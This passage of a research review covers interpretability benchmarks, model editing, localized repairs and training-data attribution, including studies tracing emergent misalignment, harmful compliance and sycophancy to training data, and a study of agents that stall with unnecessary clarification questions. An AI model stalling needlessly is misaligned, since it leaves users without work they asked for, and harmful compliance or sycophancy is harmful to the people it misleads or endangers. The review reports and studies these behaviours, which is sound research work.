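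Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, trained 86 more realistic networks. Of these, 85 follow algorithms from Tracr. The other follows a simplified circuit for completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", where the answer is Mary. Gupta and colleagues assigned each step of an algorithm to a component, then trained the network to meet three requirements:

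- The network gives the right answers.
- Replacing an assigned component's activation with one from another input changes the output exactly as it would change the algorithm's output.
- Replacing the activation of any other component leaves the output unchanged.

An earlier training method lacked the last requirement, so unassigned components could perform part of the computation even when the assigned ones behaved correctly. That would have made the answer key wrong. The 16 networks in the main evaluation met both replacement requirements in every validation test.

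Gupta and colleagues used these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. Automatic Circuit Discovery, which tests connections by removing them one at a time and keeps those whose removal matters, clearly beat a method that learns which components to keep. Basic attribution patching, which estimates each effect from a single gradient, did poorly. A version that averages the gradient over several intermediate points did nearly as well as Automatic Circuit Discovery.

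These networks are small, and each performs one task in components the researchers picked. As with seeded faults in software, a method that does well on a planted circuit may do worse on one that arose in ordinary training.

### Scores on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (*MIB*), which covers both planted and natural circuits. They trained one network with a known circuit for the Mary and John task, and tested circuit-finding methods on four ordinary language models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-3.1-8B, using name completion, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions.

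For the known circuit, the score is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen connection in the circuit above a randomly chosen one outside it. For the ordinary models there is no answer key, so Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness, or how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour without the rest of the network. They replaced all activations outside the circuit with those from a contrasting prompt and calculated:

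**faithfulness = (circuit − empty) / (full − empty)**

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the correct answer over the contrasting one. "Circuit" is that preference with only the circuit intact, "empty" is the preference with every component replaced, and "full" is the preference in the unaltered model. If these are 7, −1 and 9, faithfulness is (7 + 1)/(9 + 1), or 0.8. Mueller and colleagues repeated this for circuits of many sizes and averaged how far faithfulness was from 1, so a lower average is better.

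| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2, names (lower is better) | Llama-3.1, names (lower is better) | Llama-3.1, hard science questions (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Exact patching of each connection | 0.28 | 0.02 | not run | not run |
| Attribution patching | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.18 |
| Gradient averaged between two inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
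| Gradient averaged between two sets of activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.37 |

Averaging gradients between activations recovered the known circuit best. Attribution patching with average activations as the replacement values came second, scoring 0.78. Averaging gradients between inputs was the most faithful method overall on the ordinary models, but it scored slightly below plain attribution patching on the known circuit. This is weak evidence that faithfulness and circuit recovery conflict in general, because it comes from a single network with a planted circuit.

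Exact patching did worse than chance on the known circuit, even though the other methods in the table only approximate it. Mueller and colleagues suggest they may have used too few examples because the method is slow. Exact patching also measures one connection at a time, which may not predict the effect of removing many together.

Another part of the benchmark concerns intermediate values, such as whether to carry the one in 17 + 25. To test a proposed location, Mueller and colleagues replaced its activations with those from 30 + 47, which needs no carrying. If the location stores only the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. Methods trained specifically to find the value did best, while features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the original activations.

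Later methods have improved the faithfulness scores. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, report gains from averaging several methods and from discarding connections whose estimated effect changes sign across samples. They give no scores on the known circuit for these entries, so it isn't clear whether the new methods are better at finding true circuits.

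### When the worse circuit gets the better score

Faithfulness can be misleading because replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the components inside it. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how often this leads to the wrong choice. They swapped some parts of known or previously studied circuits for others, keeping each circuit the same size. They then compared each circuit's faithfulness with how often it gave the same answer as the full model on new prompts.

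The result depended heavily on the replacement values. One task was to complete a range of years with an end year later than the start year. The worse of two altered circuits had the higher faithfulness score in 4.4% of comparisons when the replacements were activations from other prompts, and in 53.4% when they were zeros. In one of Gupta and colleagues' networks, replacement with zeros favoured the worse circuit in 72% of comparisons between the known circuit and altered versions. The worse circuits matched the full model's answers an average of 61 percentage points less often.

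Wrong choices also occurred among circuits that four discovery methods had found on their own. Even with activations from other prompts, the worse circuit scored higher in 13% to 24% of comparisons, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues restored some of the full model's signals in 100 persistent cases, which reversed the wrong choice in 96. This supports their explanation that the altered inputs partly cause the wrong choices. But their test of which circuit is better also replaces outside signals, so it doesn't establish which circuit the model normally uses.

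### Several circuits for one behaviour

Comparing a tool's output with a single correct circuit also assumes that there is only one. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on a network small enough to try every possible circuit. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its output perfectly. Each circuit had an average of 536 consistent interpretations of its neurons as logic gates.

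When Méloux and colleagues increased each hidden layer from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit explanations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on up to four tasks at once reduced the number, so a language model that does thousands of things may have fewer explanations for each than these toy networks do.

Circuits that look different may still share most of the connections that matter. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a simple copying task. Given A B C D and later A B C, the model should predict D. The circuits varied with how common the copied words were, and repeated extractions from similar words also gave different circuits. But connections found with rare words also worked for common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most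 of the word groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also trained small networks to use different components for two different rules, and their tests detected the difference. It is therefore unlikely that the tests simply missed separate mechanisms for rare and common words. In a different setting, *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) reports the opposite result. It varied seven choices in the analysis and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. Researchers therefore seem to need to test whether circuits are equivalent in each case.

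Alternatives also exist within small groups of neurons. In an essay on interpretable neurons, the company Goodfire shows that removing 18 neurons makes Qwen3-32B answer "Simba" instead of "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how many neurons such a change needs, using three smaller models and questions with an intermediate step, such as naming the film's main character before naming his uncle. Copying the activations of 12 chosen neurons from the simpler question into the full one made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases.

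Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of each group. For the Lion King question, as few as four, seven or eight neurons were enough to change the preferred answer, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 cases, the group contained two subsets with no neurons in common, each of which changed the answer on its own. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model had been less confident and in 4 of the 13 where it had been more confident. Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the results, so that pattern needs confirming.

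When changing either of two subsets of neurons can change a network's answer, a benchmark that lists only one subset as correct would mark a tool wrong for finding the other. The same happens with software bugs, where valid patches for one bug often change different lines.

A large effect doesn't show that the chosen neurons contain the answer either. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 neurons to zero cut a model's preference for the correct capital city by 27%, while zeroing random neurons did almost nothing. But replacing the 12 neurons' activations with those from questions about other countries had almost no effect, because the neurons had nearly the same values on every question. The model's answers depended on these neurons, but there was no sign that they stored which city was correct.

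### Editing facts at the layers where tracing finds them

Meng and colleagues chose where to edit facts in language models using causal tracing, which restores activations in a run with damaged input. Their editing method, ROME, changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new answer, for example completing "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in" with "Sweden". *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit.

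They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, then edited each fact at nine different layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved:

**edit success = (after − before) / (1 − before)**

If an edit raises the probability of "Sweden" from 0.02 to 0.51, its score is the increase divided by the largest possible increase, 0.49/0.98, or 0.5. If tracing identifies the best layer to edit, edits should score higher at layers where restoring activations had recovered more of the original answer's probability.

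They didn't. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in success they could predict from different information:

| Information used | Share of variation explained |
|---|---|
| Tracing effect | 1.6% |
| Which layer they edited | 94.7% |
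| Both | 94.8% |

On their own, these figures overstate the case. ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variation probably reflects the last layer's poor results, and there was little other variation for tracing to predict.

In a wider set of experiments, Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing predicts where an edit will succeed, using four editing methods and five kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening one the model already knew. The choice of layer to edit explained 58.5% of the variation in edit success on average, and adding the tracing effect explained at most a further 3.2%. The relationship was clearest when they trained the model to give the correct answer despite noise in the input, which closely matches the conditions of causal tracing. Even then, always editing an early or middle layer worked better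 than using the tracing results to choose one.

Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, though only some do. An edit at another layer may override what the model has already retrieved. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 2 units to the score for "Spain", for a total of 10. If an edit makes layer 15 add 12 units to the score for "Sweden", the model will answer "Sweden" although layers 5 to 9 haven't changed. Tracing would correctly locate the source of "Spain" but wouldn't show that layer 15 was also a good place to edit.

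Causal tracing was still useful for broader choices. It identified the last token of the subject as important, and ROME works better on average there than at other tokens. The negative result is about choosing a layer for each fact, and it comes from short factual prompts and two models of modest size. Other behaviours or finer locations could give different results.

### Random attention heads that work as well

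Researchers often present a successful edit at a located component as evidence that the location is correct. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, examined how strong this evidence is. They used Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and 817 questions that people often answer wrongly because of common misconceptions.

They first repeated an earlier method for making a model more truthful. They trained a probe on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones, and selected the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. They then added a fixed adjustment to each selected head's output, in the direction of the difference between its average activations on true and false answers.

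This standard edit worked much better on the selected heads than on random ones. Wang and Veitch drew 16 random sets of 16 heads, and editing many of these sets had no noticeable effect on truthfulness. By the usual reasoning, this difference shows that the selected heads were special.

But the method had used the same activations both to choose the heads and to design the edits. A head with a poor probe would also get a poorly aimed adjustment, so its edit might fail even if a better one would have worked. Wang and Veitch therefore searched for the best edit at each location. They trained small adjustments only at the chosen heads to make true answers more likely and false ones less likely. For comparison, they trained similar adjustments across all heads in every layer.

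The optimised edit at the 16 selected heads produced answers about as truthful and informative as the edit across the whole model. But optimised edits at the random heads were often just as good, including at heads that had seemed useless under the standard edit. The result at the selected heads is therefore weaker evidence that truthfulness is located there than it would seem on its own.

Sixteen heads might give an optimiser enough freedom to produce almost any behaviour. Wang and Veitch therefore picked 24 heads at random and optimised an edit at each one separately. At five of these heads, the edit matched the one made across the whole model, but none of the five had an accurate probe.

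A well-chosen addition to the residual stream can probably influence the answer when made at any of many heads, whatever those heads normally do. The selected heads kept one advantage, because editing them raised the probabilities of true answers on multiple-choice questions slightly more than editing other heads did. They may therefore have some connection with what the model knows, even though they weren't needed to control what it writes.

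The experiment covers one behaviour in one model, but it shows that a convincing test of a location must compare it with random locations that receive an equally good edit.

### Removing knowledge and keeping the rest

Unlearning means training a model to lose particular knowledge, such as how to make a biological weapon, without harming its other abilities. A precise location sounds especially useful here, because changing fewer components should leave more of the model intact. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) argues for this approach. Its method, according to *A Comprehensive Survey of Machine Unlearning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), uses probes or path patching to find where a model looks up facts and then retrains only those parts.

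The evidence for repairing a model at the located component is mixed. *SoK* (2025), a review of unlearning, describes controlled experiments in which changing randomly chosen regions removed knowledge just as effectively as changing located ones. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) notes that studies of unlearning and fact editing commonly report large advantages for located regions over random ones.

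The type of knowledge may explain some of the disagreement. *Navigating by Old Maps* compares unlearning facts about biology, which depend mainly on MLP blocks, with unlearning the skill of continuing a repeated pattern, which depends mainly on attention heads. The components behind attention-based skills were much more likely to shift during further training. A location found before a repair can therefore be out of date before the repair is finished. This doesn't happen with a line of code, which stays where it is until someone edits it.

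The overlap between the unwanted knowledge and the rest of what a model knows also matters. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) varied only the model, keeping the data and unlearning algorithms the same. With all three algorithms, models that kept different knowledge more separate lost less of what they were supposed to retain. If two kinds of knowledge depend on the same components, removing one risks damaging the other, even when those components have been located perfectly.

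*Storage Is Not Strategy* (2026) treats location as one input in deciding where to intervene. *LACUNA* (2026) provides a testbed for measuring how precisely unlearning methods locate their targets.

### An agent that asks unnecessary questions

*Human Interventions as Labels* (Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe, October 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of repairs at a located site with repairs across a whole model. It studies agents that ask for clarification when they don't need it. A user might say "Ship the Sam draft now" when only one draft is addressed to Sam, and the agent asks which draft to send. In a matching task with the same instruction, two drafts fit, so the question is reasonable. A good repair has to stop the unnecessary questions and keep the reasonable ones.

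Zavattari and colleagues tested 13 model families and found five suitable because they sometimes asked unnecessary questions and sometimes acted directly. In each of the five, they found a direction in the activations that separated asking from acting. Moving the activations along this direction at one layer turned 72% to 100% of unnecessary questions into actions on new tasks. Random directions almost never turned questions into actions, but they were tried only with a gentler adjustment. At that strength, the real direction changed 12% to 20% of decisions in four models and 75% in Microsoft's Phi-4, still clearly more than random directions did.

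They also looked for where the models represented whether a request was ambiguous. In four of the five models, the activations correctly represented a clear request as clear even when the agent asked for clarification. Changing this representation had almost no effect on whether the agent asked, in the two models where they tried it. Training such a model to detect ambiguity better would therefore target something that already works.

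Zavattari and colleagues then made the repair permanent by training on corrected examples. One version changed only a band of layers around the located site, and the other changed all layers. To pass, an edited model had to need at least 50% less supervision, lose no more than 10 of about 100 reasonable questions, and lose no more than 5 points on a test of general ability. They repeated most of the comparisons three times:

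| Model | Located layers: runs passed | All layers: runs passed | Main problem with the located edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | none |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 | stopped asking altogether |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 | lost 12 to 15 reasonable questions |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 | lost 51 to 92 reasonable questions |
| Phi-4 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | reduced supervision too little in two runs |

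On Qwen, editing only the located layers reduced the need for supervision by 84% to 86%, and training all layers reduced it by 78% to 86%. Training all layers also made the model ask 11 to 14 fewer reasonable questions and start repeating questions that the user had already answered. Restricting the repair to the located layers greatly reduced these side effects. In the other four models, however, the restricted edit passed in only 1 of 10 runs, compared with 9 of 10 for training all layers.

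The results on Gemma suggest one reason why. When Zavattari and colleagues trained only three layers, the model couldn't learn the corrections. When they trained 8 to 12 layers, it learned never to ask. It needed 18 of its 26 layers trained to learn to ask when the request was ambiguous. A single layer was enough to flip the decision about whether to ask, but learning when to flip it took many more layers. An experiment that only tests whether a component can change a behaviour would not reveal this difference.

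Zavattari and colleagues tried to predict which models would benefit from a located edit. Their first rule used the overlap between the direction for asking and a direction for the style of the reply. After it failed on OLMo, they proposed another based on how deep in the network the located site was. Both rules gave wrong predictions for Phi-4, and they did not fit a third to the same five models. For now, a developer would have to train both versions and compare them. The comparison also doesn't show whether a different band of eight layers would have worked just as well on Qwen, and Wang and Veitch's result is a reason to check that.

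The located site was more dependable as a place to intervene while the agent was running. On Qwen, Zavattari and colleagues adjusted the activations only when probes indicated that the request was clear and that the agent was about to ask a question anyway. Over 200 new tasks, failures fell from 86–95 to 16–24, and the agent asked almost as many reasonable questions as before. Telling the agent not to ask unnecessary questions made it need slightly more supervision.

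These results come from an artificial environment with one-line requests and three items to choose from. But a discarded part of the project shows why investigators should look outside the network before searching its layers. Zavattari and colleagues originally planned to study agents that asked a reasonable question, received the answer and then asked again. Three models did this in 45% to 67% of tasks. The cause was the program that ran the agents, which didn't show them their previous question. When the researchers included that question in the prompt, both models they tested stopped asking again.

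## Tracing misbehaviour to training data

Researchers can also look for the cause of a network's misbehaviour in its training data. Training-data attribution means working out how the behaviour would change if certain examples had been left out of training. The direct method is to retrain the network without those examples. Testing every example this way would take one training run per example, so researchers mostly estimate the effects and retrain only to check the estimates.

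*LMD3* (2024) points out that this work assumes a behaviour comes from a small part of the training data. When that is true, a developer can read the responsible examples and delete them. The assumption seems to be false for several unwanted traits of language models.

### The influence function

Training adjusts a model's weights to reduce its loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the training examples. An influence function estimates the effect of removing one example, by the following reasoning:

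1. Each example pulls the weights in the direction that would reduce its own loss. The gradient of that loss gives the direction and strength of the pull. When training has finished, the pulls of all the examples cancel out.
2. Without one example, the other pulls no longer cancel, so the weights shift until they do.
3. The size of the shift depends on the curvature, which is how sharply the total loss rises as the weights move away from their final values. A sharper rise means a smaller shift, so the formula divides the example's gradient by the curvature.
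4. The gradient of the behaviour is how much the behaviour changes as the weights change. Multiplying it by the shift gives the change in behaviour.

**estimated change = (gradient of behaviour) × (1 / curvature) × (gradient of example's loss)**

Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and predicts y by multiplying x by w. It is trained on six examples: two copies of A (x = 2, y = 13), two of B (x = 1, y = 10) and two of C (x = 1, y = 0). The total squared error is smallest when w is 6. The behaviour of interest is the prediction for x = 1, which is then 6. Its gradient with respect to w is 1.

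If the loss is half the squared error, the curvature is the sum of x² over all six examples, or 12. For A, the model predicts 12 instead of 13, so the gradient of the loss is −2 (the error of 1 times x, negative because raising w would reduce the loss). The estimated effect of removing one copy of A is 1 × 1/12 × (−2), or −0.17. Refitting the model without that copy gives a prediction of 5.75, an actual change of −0.25.

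| Examples removed | Estimated change | Real change |
|---|---|---|
| one A | −0.17 | −0.25 |
| one B | −0.33 | −0.36 |
| one C | +0.50 | +0.55 |
| both As | −0.33 | −1.00 |
| both Bs | −0.67 | −0.80 |

The estimates are too small for single examples but rank them correctly, while their ranking of pairs is wrong. A developer who wanted to lower the prediction by deleting two examples would pick both Bs from the top of the list, but deleting both As lowers it more. Deleting only one A has little effect because the other holds the weight nearly in place.

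*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) calls such effects masked and gives an exact formula for models of this kind. The formula divides by the curvature left after the removal, which is 8 without one A and 4 without both. *Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that even perfect scores for single examples can fail to pick the best group, because the examples' effects can amplify one another or cancel out. These interactions can matter in practice. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026), image classifiers trained on data chosen with the ordinary formula did worse than those trained on data chosen at random.

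In a neural network, the curvature is a table with an entry for every pair of weights, which is far too large to use directly. EK-FAC approximates it with much smaller tables for each layer. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) lists some deeper problems. The reasoning above assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier. The curvature can also be zero or negative in some directions, and the usual corrections for this change what the formula measures. Training twice on the same data can also produce different models, so the effect of removing one example may be smaller than the random variation between training runs.

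### Cheaper scores

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the curvature and measure how similar the example's gradient is to the gradient of the behaviour. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, introduced a more careful one:

1. Treat the model's output as if it changed at a constant rate with each weight.
2. Compress every gradient from one number per weight to a few thousand numbers, using a random projection that roughly preserves how similar any two gradients are.
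3. Apply a standard leave-one-out formula, much like the influence function, to the compressed gradients.
4. Repeat this for several models trained on random parts of the data, and average the results.
5. Set the small scores to zero.

*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the errors these steps introduce. The constant-rate assumption adds a substantial error, but highly influential examples still stand out. Compressing the gradients too far can hide these examples.

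Other methods compare activations instead of gradients. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations associated with a trait, such as malice or sycophancy. To score a training example, researchers have the model write its own answer to the example's prompt, then measure how much further the training answer lies in the trait's direction than the model's answer does. If the training answer measures 5 and the model's answer measures 2, the score is 3, and training on the example should push the model towards the trait. A variant called the vector filter takes even less compute because it doesn't generate the model's own answer.

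*Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) shows that both scores roughly approximate an influence function whose target is the persona vector instead of a particular output. For 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds, the comparison with the model's own answers took 142 seconds, and an ordinary influence function took 1,161 seconds.

Plain text search doesn't use the model. The standard method, BM25, ranks training documents by the words they share with the output in question and gives rare words more weight.

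### Testing the scores by retraining

Park and colleagues also proposed the linear datamodelling score, the usual measure of attribution accuracy. They drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half, and averaged the models' outputs on a test example. They then predicted each average by adding up the attribution scores of the examples in that half. The linear datamodelling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and real averages, where 1 means the predictions put the halves in the right order. TRAK reached about 0.36 for classifiers of small photographs.

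An attribution method can score highly for ranking retrained models without producing a short list of examples worth reading. Suppose 5,000 of 25,000 training examples contribute equally to a trait. A method that assigns those 5,000 the same value and the rest zero could perfectly rank models retrained on different halves of the data, because the trait's strength depends on how many of the 5,000 each half contains. But the method's top ten examples would be an arbitrary ten of the 5,000, and deleting them would remove 0.2% of the cause.

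The measure also misses some errors about groups. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (2026) points out that quite different group effects can produce the same individual scores, and therefore the same predictions. *Concept-TRAK* (2025) notes that when a trait such as wearing glasses appears in over half of the images, many examples of it remain after researchers remove the top half of the list.

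A more direct test is to delete the flagged examples, retrain, and ideally compare the result with that of deleting the same number at random. Park and colleagues instead compared deleting TRAK's choices with deleting those of BM25, a text-search method, for a language model that had learned facts from short texts. On a benchmark that counts a text as correct if it states the fact, BM25 scored 0.77 and TRAK 0.42, where 1 means a correct text always comes first. But deleting TRAK's choices and retraining cut accuracy on those facts by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the texts the benchmark counts as correct.

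The texts that state a fact may not matter most for learning it. A model can infer that the largest pyramid is in Egypt from one text that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. It can also learn from a text about Bulgarians to call someone from Korea "Korean". A benchmark that accepts only texts stating the fact has the same weakness as a fault localization benchmark that accepts only the lines in a reference patch.

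Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on small language models they had trained with and without particular material. For facts such as Paris being the capital of France, at most 35% of the ten training sentences ranked most influential mentioned both places. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten mentioned only one of the places, and some were fragments like "Buenos Aires, October 23."

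Removing the direct evidence for a fact often didn't remove the fact from the model. The Wikipedia model answered correctly on about 660 of the facts tested, and it lost only 261 of them when Sindlinger and colleagues retrained it without the sentences that mentioned both items in a fact. Their filter may have missed some sentences, and some of the remaining correct answers may have been good guesses. Text search did best when a single word identified the example. It found sentences with reflexive pronouns such as "himself" every time, while the best influence function found them 30% of the time.

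### Tracing emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning a model on bad advice about one subject can make it give harmful answers about others, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) looked for the training examples responsible. They fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B-SFT, an open language model, on 5,900 examples of bad career advice. They asked it 44 questions on other subjects, such as how to put out a pan of burning oil, and had another model judge the answers.

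They scored every example with EK-FAC, removed a fifth of the data and retrained, with 12 runs for each condition. For comparison, they also removed examples at random or according to WildGuard, a classifier that detects harmful text:

| Fifth of the data removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|
| none | 45% |
| random | about 45% |
| most influential | about 40% |
| least influential | almost 55% |
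| most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

The influence scores contain information, since removing the top or bottom fifth of the data led to misalignment rates about 15 points apart. But the trait hardly weakened, because training on a random 5% of the data was enough to produce roughly the full rate of misalignment, and removing 20% leaves sixteen times that amount.

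The list also depended on the model. When Paulo and colleagues removed examples according to another model's scores, the effect on OLMo was generally smaller than when they used OLMo's own. Bad advice that strongly affects one model may have little effect on another, so a developer can't assume that a published list applies to their own model.

Deletion works much better when the bad examples are easy to recognise and the developer can remove nearly all of them. Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. They removed half of the mixture according to several methods and fine-tuned again:

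| How they chose the 6,000 examples to remove | Share of the bad advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| none removed | 0% | 18.7% |
| at random | 50% | 13.9% |
| EK-FAC | 71% | 12.2% |
| similarity of activation changes | 68% | 6.1% |
| probe on activations | 76% | 2.7% |
| language model reading each example | 97% | 0% |

The best method here just detected bad advice, without estimating anything about training. EK-FAC removed slightly more of the bad advice than the activation method but left twice as much misalignment. This fits Paulo and colleagues' finding that some bad examples matter more than others, though it could also be chance.

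Kowal and colleagues had more success with influence functions. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, each half harmless and half bad, and rated the resulting models for malice. Removing the examples with the highest influence scores and retraining substantially reduced malice on every dataset. Influence functions targeting a persona vector did best. The vector filter was competitive when the bad examples resembled the trait, as with bad medical advice, but sometimes failed completely when they were wrong answers to maths problems.

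### Traits that nobody planted

In the experiments above, researchers chose the bad data themselves. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* instead traces a harmful trait that arose by accident in OLMo 2 7B. After preference training, the model complied with some harmful requests it had previously refused, as long as they included a formatting instruction. An example is a request for a message of no more than 50 words that spreads false information about a competitor.

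Goodfire's researchers averaged the difference in activations between complying and refusing, then ranked all 378,000 preference pairs by how closely each pair's activation difference matched that average. Removing the top 30,000 pairs (8%) and retraining cut the rate of harmful responses by 63%. Removing the same number of pairs chosen by a gradient method or a language model was less effective, although both of those methods did better for the smallest removals. Scoring the full dataset this way cost about $30, compared with $320 for the gradient method and $500 for the language model.

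This was a large reduction, but more than a third of the behaviour remained. Two other changes worked better: swapping the preferred and rejected responses in the flagged pairs cut the behaviour by 78%, and dropping all the data from four of the 20 models that had written the responses cut it by 84%. The 84% figure isn't fairly comparable with the result for the list of single pairs, because those four models probably wrote far more than 8% of the data.

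Rosser and Lee got much worse results for a chatbot's ordinary habits. They fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 7B on 25,000 documents, a 1% sample of the developers' data, and studied seven behaviours, including using bold text, presenting both sides of an issue and telling users that their feelings are valid. For each behaviour, they removed the 10% or 25% of documents ranked highest by a probe, a language model, activations or EK-FAC. Refusal of harmful requests was the only behaviour that clearly fell more than it did when they removed documents at random.

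Only about 0.2% of the documents contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings", but removing the top 10% of documents didn't make the model say that feelings are valid any less often. Removing the bold markers from every document didn't reduce the model's use of bold text either. When Rosser and Lee trained the model only on coding problems, it still developed most of the behaviours, though some were weaker.

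They suggest that the behaviours may come from small contributions by a great many documents, or that the model may have learned them earlier, as parts of a helpful-assistant character that fine-tuning merely brings out. They lean towards the second explanation for this model, because an earlier stage of its training had already included instructions and worked reasoning. When they started from a checkpoint before that stage, filtering worked somewhat better. Their shortened training also produced an assistant that gave a usable answer only about half the time, so some of the measured changes may reflect whether the model was acting as an assistant at all.

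Sycophancy seems to be similarly hard to filter out. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports that very few training examples looked sycophantic on their own, and that filtering the data didn't help. But penalising the model during training for relying on an internal direction for sycophancy stopped the trait from increasing. Using a ranking like Yang and colleagues' to decide which datasets to drop may therefore not prevent the misbehaviour.

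Sometimes the ranked units are too large. *IF-GUIDE* (Coalson, Bae and colleagues, 2025) traced toxic language in Pythia-160M, a small language model. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) summarises the results. Removing the top 10% of documents reduced toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half reduced it by 33%, but raised the model's measured prediction error by 21%. Scoring individual tokens and penalising about 2% of them during training reduced toxicity to between a quarter and a tenth of its former level, with little loss of fluency. The harmful parts were short passages in otherwise useful documents.

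### Many examples and many faults

A trait with thousands of small causes resembles a program with many faults. In both cases, removing one cause leaves the others in place, and scoring each possible cause separately can miss a group that matters. The two As in the worked example mask each other, much as one fault can hide another.

A program's faults can usually be separated, since fixing one typically makes some failing test pass. This is the idea behind FLITSR. But if every flattering answer from a model depends slightly on thousands of training examples, no answer can be traced to a single example, and removing one changes too little to measure.

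The examples may not be defective either. A correct solution to a coding problem is not a fault, even if training on it helps to bring out a chatbot's political leanings. A program works once every fault is fixed, but a model trained without any of the flagged examples can still have the trait if it acquired it in an earlier stage of training.

A developer facing a trait like this might do better to look for a source that the suspicious examples share than to flag more of them. In OLMo 2, removing the responses from four models reduced the trait more than removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs. If the trait predates the current training stage, the developer would have to look at earlier data or change the training method.

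### What people learned from reading the examples

Paulo and colleagues couldn't find a convincing explanation for why some bad advice influenced the model more. They had a language model rate the examples for wrongness, potential harm, the user's vulnerability, subtlety and overconfidence. Influential examples tended to be more overconfident and more clearly wrong, but the correlation was only moderate. Choosing training data by influence changed misalignment more than choosing it by these ratings, but the influence scores didn't reveal what was wrong with the data.

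Reading the list was more useful in Goodfire's case. In all five of the top-ranked pairs, the preferred response complied with a crude or harmful request and the rejected one refused. This suggested that the labels were reversed, and the 78% reduction from swapping them supports that diagnosis. But the researchers had built the probe from examples of complying and refusing, so they already knew what kind of pair to expect. In both studies the researchers read the examples themselves, so the results are little evidence of how well an outsider would do.

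We have good reasons to test such readings before trusting them. Kowal and colleagues warn that people who look through a few top examples can miss patterns or see the ones they expect. Their analysis of an answer recommending violent revenge shows how this could happen. An ordinary influence function mostly picked out training data about legal terms, tax relief and restaurants, apparently because the answer also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. When they aimed the function at the persona vector instead, it picked out data about oppression, crime and conspiracy theories.

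Matlin and colleagues point out that a pattern can be easy to understand even if the model doesn't depend on it. In the toxicity study, documents scored highly because they shared common function words with toxic text, contained odd tokens in harmless passages, or contained toxic passages. Someone reading the top documents would probably have noticed the toxic passages and missed the other two causes.

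## What human and AI auditors gain from interpretability tools

Researchers who traced misbehaviour to training data mostly read their own lists and often knew what they had put into the data. An auditor, who looks for hidden or unwanted behaviour in a model, usually starts out knowing much less. The closest counterpart to user studies of software debugging is an experiment that gives auditors a model and a tool for examining it, where the experimenters know the model's defect but the auditors don't.

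### People looking at explanations

The early experiments used explanations of single predictions. An attribution map, for example, highlights the parts of a photograph that most affected a classifier's answer. If the classifier recognises boats by the water around them, the map should highlight the water.

*Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes two experimental designs that Ribeiro and colleagues used in 2016. In the first, people saw the predictions of a model with a known bug, with or without explanations, and had to identify what the model was doing wrong and decide whether to trust it. In the second, they saw explanations for two models of similar accuracy, only one of which had a bug, and chose the model they preferred. The second task is easier than most debugging, since someone guessing would be right half the time.

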